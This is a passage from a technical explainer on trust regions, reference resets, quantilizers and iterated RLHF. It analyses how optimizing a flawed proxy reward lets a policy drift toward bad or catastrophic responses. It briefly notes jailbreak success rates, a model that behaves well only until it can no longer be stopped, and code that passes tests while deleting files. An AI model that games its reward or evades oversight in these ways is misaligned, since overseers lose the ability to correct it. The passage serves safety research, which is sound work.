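Proving that an algorithm can meet this tolerance requires further assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that the model's internal features are fixed, so training adjusts only a linear layer on top of them, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO with resets and no clipping needs a number of updates roughly proportional to C/ε³. Halving the gap takes about eight times as many updates, compared with an exponential increase for REINFORCE in the construction above. β can also stay constant instead of shrinking with ε, so the penalty can remain strong.

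In this theory, the penalty defines the target, and clipping only limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large. The clipping range must be wide enough to leave the target unclipped. If rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty coefficient β equals R, the ratio for a whole response must be allowed to range from 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty permits a narrower range.

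The analysis also covers the method behind the Kimi language models. This method has no explicit KL penalty and trains the policy so that β · log[new(y)/reference(y)] matches the reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting the average introduces a small bias, so the method needs a stronger implicit penalty and more rounds. The number of updates then grows in proportion to 1/ε^3.5.

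Huang and colleagues note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps per round, and suggest solving each round more accurately. They model a response as a single action, so their theory doesn't cover agents that interact with an environment over many turns.

The larger limitation for safety is that "best" means highest-scoring under the reward used in training. In the example of A, B and C, the best response is C, the bad one, so preserving coverage would mean keeping the policy able to produce it.

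### Hard resets in long training runs

DeepSeek-R1's developers reset the reference every 400 steps. In a 2025 method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Nvidia researchers instead reset it when progress stalls. According to Huang and colleagues, the ProRL researchers found that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the training objective and slow the updates.

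*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a full training recipe from the same group. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with automatic checks. Training took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, with β = 0.0001.

The first run ended when scores on held-out problems fell, including a sharp drop in competitive programming. The researchers then copied the current policy into the reference, cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients and continued with the same settings. Scores began to improve again. In later runs, the researchers reset the reference whenever progress leveled off, often while changing another setting, such as the number of responses sampled per problem or the maximum response length.

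By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and scored poorly even on simple arithmetic.

These results show that training can continue productively through several resets, but they don't show that moving the reference caused the gains. Each reset also cleared the optimizer, and no experiment changed the reference alone. The penalty was also so weak that a response 100 nats from the reference would lose only 0.01 in reward. Liu and colleagues saw sudden spikes in the measured divergence, but these may partly reflect how they estimated it. Their estimator includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's for each sampled token. If the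 policy samples a token that it gave a probability of 0.00001 and the reference gave 0.1, that token alone adds about 10,000 to the estimate.

The scores for mathematics, programming and science are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with hundreds of attempts. Liu and colleagues measured only task performance, not safety.

### Resets in preference training

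Moving the reference can also help DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO. It uses either hard resets or soft updates, which blend some of the policy's weights into the reference after every training step.

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to responses outside the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this is hard to reverse because the training signal fades. The weight on each pair's gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to favor the preferred response more than the reference does. Once β times the change in log-odds reaches 3, the weight is about 0.05. A hard reset returns it to 0.5. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, DPO moved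 probability onto sequences outside the training pair, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it away from them.

The researchers then trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a reset every 512 steps, TR-DPO won 49.4% of 500 comparisons and DPO won 41.0%, a margin of 8.4 points. The same change to IPO and KTO, two related training methods, gave margins of 14.3 and 15.0 points.

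Training made one pass over 73,396 pairs in batches of 128, or about 573 steps, so a model with a reset every 512 steps had only one reset, about 60 steps before the end. More frequent resets did harm in a smaller model with 2.8 billion parameters, where TR-DPO with resets every 64 steps lost to DPO by 59.6% to 30.4%. At 12 billion parameters, TR-DPO with resets every 512 steps also lost to DPO, but narrowly, by 45.6% to 42.0%.

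The gains were larger on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The table shows length-adjusted win rates in percent for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with either a reset every 32 steps or a soft update that gave the policy a weight of 0.8.

| Starting model | Method | Fixed reference | Hard resets | Soft updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.7 | 27.3 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 28.1 | 29.5 |
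| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 16.5 | 14.7 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 41.3 | 37.9 |

The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so small differences in training could account for some of the gains. The best interval differed widely between experiments. Resetting every 32 steps worked well here, although resetting every 64 steps had damaged the summarization model.

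If every step were exact, resets would have the same effect as a smaller β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model with many values of β and comparing models at the same KL divergence from the starting model. At small divergences, DPO and TR-DPO were about equally good. At larger ones, DPO's quality began to fall while TR-DPO's was still rising, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. Resets therefore changed the path of training as well as how far the policy moved.

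Quality in that comparison was the average of GPT-4's scores for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on 150 provocative prompts, so safety made up only one-fifth of it. The researchers also tested the Llama models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Updating the reference made the models more useful but no harder to attack. The most effective prompt template from one automated attack worked on 97% of harmful questions with DPO and on 98% or 99% with the two versions of TR-DPO. Another attack succeeded every time against every model.

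### Averaged anchors

A running average moves the anchor a little at every step, which avoids the sudden change of a hard reset. After each update, the developer sets

anchor weights = m · old anchor weights + (1 − m) · policy weights

With m = 0.99, the anchor reflects roughly the last 100 steps.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how far the policy gets ahead of such an anchor. EMA stands for exponential moving average. Consider one direction in the space of weights. Let a be the learning rate, g the reward's gradient, and λ a measure of how sharply KL divergence rises in that direction. Then

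next gap = (m − aβλ) · gap + a · g

If aβλ exceeds 1 + m, each correction overshoots by more than the last and training becomes unstable. Between m and 1 + m, the gap oscillates but settles down. Below m, it settles smoothly. If g and λ change slowly, the gap approaches

a · g / (1 − m + aβλ)

At each step, the anchor moves by (1 − m) times the gap between it and the policy. Once the gap is constant, the policy moves at the same speed as the anchor. With m = 0.99 and aβλ = 0.01, that speed is half what it would be without a penalty. If the anchor is fixed (m = 1), the speed falls to zero. A penalty toward an averaged anchor therefore slows the policy without limiting how far it can eventually go.

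Zhang and Ba added an averaged anchor to GRPO and a new way to estimate KL divergence, which computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples from the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, up from 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 12.8% to 34.7% on Bamboogle, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. These gains reflect both changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the anchor.

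On mathematics, the averaged anchor also improved the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. Unlike a single-attempt score, this gives some evidence that the averaged anchor preserves coverage. All of these results measure task performance.

Zhang and Ba also recommend penalizing each token's divergence separately when a model reasons at length. A penalty on the whole response also penalizes each token for divergence at every later token, which they found unhelpful when responses are long and rewards are reliable. But the separate penalty does not account for how an early token changes the situations the policy faces later. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with small changes in insulin doses.

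### Interpolating back toward the start

WARP, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses an averaged anchor during reinforcement learning. In each round it trains several policies, merges their weights, and moves the merged weights partway back toward the round's starting weights. The next round starts from the resulting weights.

In the linear model from the theory of APMD, moving back has the same effect as raising the penalty. Suppose the developer takes an exact step at β and keeps a fraction μ of the change in the weights. The probabilities are then proportional to start(y) · exp(μ · r(y)/β), as if the penalty coefficient had been β/μ, so keeping half the change is equivalent to doubling the penalty. The changes still add up from round to round, so with μ = 0.5, twenty rounds take the policy as far as ten ordinary steps.

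Interpolating toward the very first model in every round would have a different result. Each round adds 1/β to the multiplier on the reward, and the interpolation then shrinks the total by a factor of μ. The multiplier approaches

μ / [(1 − μ) · β]

However many rounds it goes through, the policy never gets further from the start than one ordinary step with μ = 0.5, or nine with μ = 0.9. This limit would keep the policy near the start but also bring back the cap on improvement that resets are meant to remove. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights.

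### A reference that only corrects mistakes

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with corrections from the reference model. They give this model the question and the policy's response, and prompt it to copy the response if it is correct and otherwise to fix it with as few changes as possible. If the revised response earns a higher reward, the policy also trains to imitate it.

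In a test on programming problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks was 25.2% at the start, 29.3% after training with DAPO (a variant of GRPO), and 33.0% after training with the refiner. The refiner increased training time by 48%. As the policy got better, the share of responses that the refiner could improve fell below 10%, but the corrections still helped.

The refiner also supplies worked corrections, so some of the gain may come from those extra examples rather than from a better constraint. In a separate experiment with PPO, a fixed KL penalty stopped progress early, training with no constraint collapsed, and training with the refiner kept improving. But Ma and colleagues had raised the learning rate until PPO with an ordinary penalty began to collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how often collapse happens at normal settings.

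This kind of reference offers little protection against a flawed reward. If the refiner replaces the policy's response C, which has a proxy reward of 2, with the better response B, which has a proxy reward of 1, the method discards the correction. The reference can correct only mistakes that the reward already penalizes. Ma and colleagues measured rewards and benchmark scores, but not safety.

### Training without a KL penalty

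Ma and colleagues report that developers have gradually dropped the KL penalty since DAPO appeared in 2025. Unlike a reward model, a program that compares an answer with a known solution stays reliable on unfamiliar responses, so the penalty seems to restrict the policy for no benefit.

The evidence on performance is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the variety of their model's outputs collapsed early in training. A small penalty reduced the problem, as did two other techniques, including a looser upper clipping limit that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that a penalty is more useful when training starts from a model that already reasons well than from a raw pretrained model. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty made their model much worse when it had 128 attempts per problem. The theorem on coverage collapse applies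 with or without a penalty toward a fixed reference, which is a reason to move the reference instead of choosing either option.

None of these comparisons tested whether removing the penalty makes harmful behavior more likely. An automatic check can be completely accurate about the answer while measuring nothing else about the response. In the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, and the researchers had to add a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. That problem was easy to notice because the responses suddenly got longer. A program that passes every test but also deletes a user's files might leave no such sign in the training statistics.

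## How risk adds up over many steps

The limit on each training step restricts how far the new policy can move from that step's anchor. After several resets, that anchor is itself a trained policy. People know the first anchor's behavior best, so the developer needs to know how far the latest policy has moved from it. Limits on probability ratios multiply from step to step. KL divergence from the first anchor can grow with the square of the number of steps, and sometimes much faster.

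### Ratio limits multiply

A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as its anchor does. If a second 0.1-quantilizer uses the first as its anchor, an action can become up to 100 times as likely as it was under the original anchor. After T rounds of q-quantilizing, an action can be at most (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it was originally.

Suppose the first anchor causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then one in 100,000 after one round and one in 10,000 after two. After six rounds the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

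The outcome can be as bad as the bound allows. If every round uses the same proxy, the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so six rounds are equivalent to a single quantilizer that samples from the top millionth. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at one in a million. If the catastrophic action has the highest proxy reward, the agent will always take it after six rounds. If catastrophic actions are spread evenly across the ranking, their probability doesn't change. The developer usually doesn't know which case applies.

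Gentler selection only delays the problem. With q = 0.5, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds.

Stacking quantilizers also takes a lot of compute. Each answer from a 0.1-quantilizer takes about ten samples from its anchor, so each answer from a stack of six takes about a million samples from the first anchor. A developer would therefore train a fast network to imitate each quantilizer before starting the next round. The ratio limit then depends on how well the network imitates rare actions, which are the hardest to imitate reliably.

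### Why KL divergence grows faster than the sum

Suppose rewards under the first anchor follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and every step uses β = 1. Each exact step raises the mean by σ²/β = 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², so each step ends 0.5 nats from where it began. After ten steps the mean is 10, and the divergence from the first anchor is 100/2 = 50 nats, although the ten single-step divergences sum to only 5 nats.

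The extra divergence comes from a change in which responses the average covers. For a first anchor, a middle policy and a new policy,

KL(new || first) = KL(new || middle) + average of log[middle(y)/first(y)] over the new policy's responses

The last term is larger than KL(middle || first) because it averages the same log-ratio over the new policy's responses instead of the middle policy's, and the new policy gives even more of the responses that the first step made likelier. In the example, the first step changes the log-probability of a response with reward r by r − 0.5. This change averages 0.5 over the middle policy's responses, which have an average reward of 1, and 1.5 over the new policy's responses, which have an average reward of 2. Adding the second step's own 0.5 nats gives a total of 2 nats after two steps. The total is 4.5 nats after three steps and T²/2 after T steps.

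The same quadratic growth appears in differential privacy, the study of how much one person's record can affect the output of a computation. Changing k records one at a time resembles taking k training steps. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) use Rényi divergence, a family of measures, indexed by α, that ranges from KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. They prove that if changing one record causes a divergence of at most ρα for every α above 1, changing k records causes a divergence of at most k²ρα. Normal distributions reach this limit.

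A cap on KL divergence alone is a weaker condition and lets the total grow faster. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the largest possible total for two steps between normal distributions. Two steps of 0.1 nats can end 0.498 nats from the start, and two steps of 1 nat can end 8.14 nats away. In the worst case, both steps keep the mean fixed and widen the distribution, which puts probability on outcomes that the first anchor almost never produced. Ten widening steps of 0.5 nats would end about 47,500 nats from the start. The reward-maximizing steps in the example above shift the distribution without widening it, so they avoid this extreme.

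For small steps of ε₁ and ε₂ nats, the limit that Xiao and colleagues derive is approximately

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

The square roots of the divergences add, so two equal steps can produce about four times the divergence of one. An earlier bound gave eight times, and researchers had used it to extend a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning from one step to several. These results suit robot controllers whose actions follow normal distributions, but they don't cover language models.

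In the reward example, a developer who wants to stay within 5 nats over ten equal steps can allow only 0.05 nats per step, because 10² · 0.05 = 5. Dividing the 5 nats by ten would give 0.5 nats per step, which is ten times too large.

### A large change hidden in small steps

Rare events show the problem more clearly. Raising a disaster's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1% takes only 0.15 nats. Suppose the developer then resets the anchor and the next step raises the probability from 1% to 20%. That step measures

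0.2 · log(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.99) = 0.43 nats

The two steps add up to 0.58 nats, but the divergence from the first anchor is

0.2 · log(0.2/10⁻⁹) + 0.8 · log(0.8) = 3.6 nats

The first step raised the disaster's log-probability by 16 nats. That rise had a weight of only 1% at the time, but it has a weight of 20% by the end. A developer who measures only from the latest anchor misses this change in weight, because that anchor already gives the disaster a 1% probability.

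The next table follows the same disaster when every step uses exactly the 0.151 nats of the first one.

| Step | Disaster probability | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL from first anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.45 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.60 | 11.1 |

A cap on the probability ratio would have blocked the first step. Under a tenfold cap, the probability of the disaster could reach at most one in 100,000 after four steps.

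It helps to keep measuring divergence from the first anchor even when training no longer penalizes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a failure called reference drift. The reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but divergence from the original model keeps climbing and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. A developer who reset the reference and measured only from the latest copy might not see that climb.

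### Demski's argument about repeated quantilizing

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, MIRI researcher Abram Demski considers what happens when quantilizers choose their own successors. His proposal starts with a distribution over question-answering systems that people consider safe, and a scoring function that people supply. A quantilizer picks high-scoring systems from that distribution. Two of them then provide the next round's starting distribution and scoring function, and the process repeats.

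Demski objects that this proposal loses the bound on risk that a single round of quantilization provides. If the starting distribution produces a catastrophic system with probability c, one round produces one with probability at most c/q. The next round starts from c/q, so its bound is c/q². The process is supposed to continue until another round would change nothing, and by then the bound may be useless.

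Mistakes can also carry forward. If a round selects a poor scoring function, that function helps choose a bad system, which then supplies part of the next round. The procedure doesn't automatically correct this, so Demski thinks each round must improve on the last, or the process can drift toward values that are consistent but wrong.

Even the first round may be unsafe if it has to search too widely. Suppose one in a million randomly drawn systems is capable and has good values, while one in a thousand is capable and has bad values. If both kinds score equally well, a quantilizer strict enough to find capable systems will select about a thousand bad ones for every good one, so c/q is far above 1 from the start.

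Demski suggests drawing candidates from systems close to the current one, which is effectively a trust region. The developer then needs to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare among small modifications of a good system. However, "small" is hard to define. Flipping the sign of a system's values might take only a tiny edit to its code, so Demski prefers to measure closeness by comparing systems' answers. But a candidate could give nearly the same answers as the current system and still recommend a slightly different scoring function, which would select a very different successor. To catch this, the measure would also have to compare the answers of the systems each candidate would produce, and perhaps those of their successors. Each extra generation makes nearby candidates harder to sample.

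### When the total risk stays finite

Demski proposes making each round better than the last at recognizing catastrophes. Later rounds could then avoid problems that earlier rounds could only hedge against. If the risk falls fast enough from round to round, the total stays small even over infinitely many rounds.

Suppose that after each round, a check removes a share m of the remaining probability of catastrophe before the policy becomes the next anchor. Quantilizing multiplies the bound by at most 1/q and the check multiplies it by 1 − m, so the bound changes by a factor of at most (1 − m)/q per round. The total bound over all rounds converges only if m is greater than 1 − q.

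With q = 0.1, checking must remove at least 90% of the remaining risk to keep the bound from growing. To halve the bound each round, (1 − m)/0.1 must equal 0.5, so checking must remove 95% each time. If the first anchor's risk is one in a million, the bounds for successive rounds are then 1 in 100,000, 1 in 200,000, 1 in 400,000, and so on. If each round's policy acts once before its check, the chance that any of them causes a catastrophe is at most the sum of these bounds, 2 in 100,000.

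| Risk removed by each check | Change in the bound per round | Bound in round 10 | Sum over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 10 | 1 (reached in round 6) | no limit |
| 80% | × 2 | 0.5% | no limit |
| 90% | none | 0.001% | no limit |
| 95% | × 0.5 | 0.000002% | 0.002% |
| 99% | × 0.1 | under one in a trillion | 0.0011% |

Even with a check that removes 80% of the risk, the bound doubles every round and reaches 1 in round 18.

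With gentler selection, each check can remove less risk, but more checks are needed. With q = 0.5, removing half the risk in each round keeps the bound steady. It takes about 3.3 such rounds to select as strongly as one round with q = 0.1, and halving the risk 3.3 times removes 90% of it, the same share that the check must remove in that single round.

Removing 95% of the remaining risk every round is hard, because whatever remains has already passed all the earlier checks. Suppose 1% of the original risk, or one in 100 million, comes from a kind of catastrophe that no check detects. The bound on that part grows tenfold each round and reaches 1 after eight rounds, only two later than with no checks at all. The calculation therefore depends on new checks detecting what the old ones missed, since repeating a check doesn't reduce the risk it can't detect.

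Demski acknowledges having no argument that the improvement would be large enough. The suggestion that each round should halve the chance of catastrophe is explicitly tentative, and the earlier systems would estimate that chance. One bad estimate could allow a catastrophe and also make later estimates less reliable.

### A total budget from the first anchor

The most direct protection is to limit the total distance from the first anchor. If no action may ever become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the first anchor, a one-in-a-million catastrophe stays at or below one in 10,000 after any number of rounds. The developer can reach this limit in two rounds with q = 0.1 or in ten with q = 0.63. The anchor can still move between rounds, because the first one is used only to measure the total distance.

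A total KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare events. Even if the developer correctly measures the divergence from the first anchor, a budget of 3.6 nats allows the 20% chance of disaster in the earlier example.

This rule limits total improvement. If the proxy's scores have standard deviation σ and are normal under the first anchor, a policy with a total ratio limit of 100 can gain at most 2.67σ in proxy reward. Dividing the limit across more rounds doesn't raise that maximum, but it gives the developer time to correct the proxy between rounds.

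*What Broke & Why* nevertheless recommends a fixed reference when the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, because refreshing it changes what the divergence measures and weakens that protection. It suggests raising β or stopping earlier, and refreshing the reference only with an algorithm designed for a moving one.

A fixed reference can also make training less effective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the first reference and lowers the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round reached its exact solution, both methods would produce the same policies. In the experiment, the schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the reward model proved good in the previous round,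 while a weaker penalty toward the original model doesn't.

A developer can combine the two by resetting the reference for training and stopping at a fixed total distance from the first anchor. The same paper has some evidence that fewer, longer rounds use that distance better. A 1-billion-parameter summarization model, trained for 1,500 steps in total, achieved a better trade-off between KL divergence and the score from a "gold" reward model (a stand-in for the true reward) when there were more steps between resets.

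### A shrinking budget per step

Another way to keep the total finite is to make each step smaller than the last. The limit on the ratio could start at 10 and be replaced by its square root at each step, giving about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on. The product of these limits never exceeds 100, so the guarantee is the same as with a total budget of 100, but training never has to stop.

In the example of responses A, B and C, a policy trained with a penalty of β = 2 in every round eventually chooses the bad response C almost always. If β instead starts at 2 and doubles each round, the reciprocals of the coefficients add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which approaches 1. The policy therefore approaches the one for β = 1, which has a true reward of 0.14, but never passes it. Starting at β = 1 would double the total and move the policy toward a true reward of 0.06, which is below the first anchor's 0.08.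 Shrinking the steps prevents unlimited drift, but the developer still has to choose a safe total.

Limiting the sum of the steps' KL divergences may not keep the policy close to the first anchor. If step t uses 1/t² nats, the steps add up to less than 1.65 nats, however many there are. But in the example with normal rewards, the square roots of the divergences add, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. After 1,000 steps, the policy is 56 nats from the first anchor. With steps of 1/t⁴ nats, it would always stay within about 2.7 nats.

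This rule leaves little room for late improvement. In the sequence of ratio limits above, the tenth step can make an action at most 0.45% more likely, even though the developer may by then have much better supervision than at the start. A total budget would let the developer save some of the distance for later steps.

### Stopping without evidence of improvement

Demski also proposes a stopping rule under which the process continues only if it can produce a system better than the current one and all earlier ones. This rule doesn't limit distance. A stricter version requires improvement on several measures at once, such as the quality of the answers, the safety of the reasoning behind them and the quality of the scoring function the system proposes. Each added requirement makes the process more likely to stop early.

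Comparing each policy only with its immediate predecessor would be weaker, especially if a new policy only has to be "no worse". Suppose a test accepts any policy that scores at most one point below the last. After twenty accepted policies, the score could be 20 points lower. This effect is known as bio-creep, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on it in medical prediction models that change over time.

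Wu and colleagues keep the current system unless there is statistical evidence that a candidate is strictly better. Chance errors still add up over many tests. If a developer tests 20 candidates, none of them better, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% when the tests are independent. Wu and colleagues also simulated adopting any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In 76.5% of the runs, at least one adopted change brought no improvement.

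Their solution is a shrinking budget for errors. If the total allowance is δ, attempt k may wrongly accept a candidate with probability at most

δ / [k(k+1)]

With a total risk budget of δ = 5%, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), everything except the first term cancels in the infinite sum, so the total never exceeds 5%. Rejected candidates also use part of the budget. With probability at least 95%, every accepted change is a real improvement by the chosen measure, however long the process runs.

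Shrinking the error allowance increases the amount of data needed much less than shrinking the steps does. Suppose a candidate is better by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the developer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 126,000 on the hundredth. But an improvement half as large needs four times as many comparisons, so the developer needs more data as progress slows. The rule therefore gives up small improvements that are real but would take too many comparisons to prove.

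It also removes any limit on the distance traveled, so its safety depends on measuring the right quantity. With β = 2 in every round, the proxy reward in the example of A, B and C rises at every step, so a stopping rule based on the proxy would never stop the process. A rule based on the true reward would stop it after two rounds, because the third lowers the true reward from 0.140 to 0.135. Rare catastrophes barely affect an average score, so the developer needs a separate measure for them or a cap on distance as a backup.

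A commenter on Demski's post doubts that anyone will find a method that stays safe at every level of capability. The commenter prefers a process in which people notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue. For example, the system could use a safe baseline policy except in a list of approved situations, which people could lengthen over time. The system would be less useful in every situation not yet on the list. The process also requires that people can see and fix failures, which the commenter acknowledges they couldn't do if a system behaved well only until it could no longer be stopped. Demski replies that judging each step "probably fine" isn't enough over a long chain of steps, and asks for an estimated probability each time.

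The guarantee from Wu and colleagues applies only while the measure of improvement stays the same. If the developer replaces the reward model between rounds, a policy that scored higher than its predecessors under the old model may score lower than one of them under the new model. The developer would then have to rescore the earlier policies before deciding whether to continue.

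## Renewing the reward model as the policy moves

A trust region limits how far a policy moves but doesn't correct a flawed proxy reward. To correct the reward, a developer can ask people to compare the current policy's responses, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons before updating the policy again. Researchers call this loop iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF).

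### Why old labels become unreliable

A reward model learns from an earlier policy's responses. In the example of responses A, B and C, the first anchor gives C, the overrated bad response, 1% of the time. If people compare 1,000 pairs of the anchor's responses, only about 20 pairs will compare C with another response. A reward model can get all of those wrong and still look accurate. Training with β = 0.5 raises the probability of C to 26%, so about 380 of the next 1,000 pairs compare C with another response, and the mistake is easy to find.

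Suppose the new labels correct every score, and the developer takes another exact step with β = 1 from this policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.06 |
| After a step on the old scores | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | −0.33 |
| After a step on the corrected scores | 0.309 | 0.622 | 0.069 | 0.55 |

With the old scores, no penalty coefficient could raise the true reward above about 0.14.

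Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, get some of this benefit without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. In the example, a comparison of A with C would count about 12 times as much as before. Their method beat standard training on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't add information about responses that nobody has compared.

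Fresh labels have a similar limit. People label only the responses the policy produces, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that these may never include a rare good one. Retraining therefore helps correct overrated responses more than it helps find underrated ones.

### Gold models and overoptimization curves

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

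Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. The first term is the initial improvement, and the second is the damage from overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000.

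Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times didn't. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

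Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every new reward model has the same a and b, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · [a − b · log(d/k)] = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, a single round peaks at a gold score of 3.1, about 106 nats from the start. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 4.3 to that score. The benefit grows with the logarithm of k, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and did not test the prediction.

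Retraining doesn't remove every kind of error in this model. Because the reward model is noisy, some responses score highly partly by luck, and selecting high scores always selects some of that luck. Gao and colleagues attribute the resulting loss to a, which stays the same in every round. Retraining reduces the damage in b, which they attribute mostly to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were better among the labeled responses, the policy might write answers far longer than any of them.

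*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the single-round experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence that the labels can support grows with that logarithm, so doubling the labels adds only about 0.69 nats. But the theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without any information about their rewards. This assumption fails in iterated RLHF, where earlier labels shape the policy that produces the next pairs, so collecting labels in rounds might do better.

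A gold model still simplifies human judgment, since people get tired and sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the design more realistic by reversing 25% of the labels, because human judges often disagree. They used open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization in PPO required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. When they trained five reward models and used the lowest score, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

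### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used the same gold model to test four rounds of RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the researchers trained a new reward model, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

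They first studied which labels to keep. The reward model could train on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all the comparisons so far, or on a total of 1,000 sampled from every round. For this comparison, each round restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences with all three options. Pooling all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every round was only slightly better than using the latest labels.

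Pooling also gave the reward model more data, up to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The other two options never exceeded 1,000, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. That threshold might differ for these models, but pooling's advantage may come from having more labels rather than from keeping examples of old mistakes in particular.

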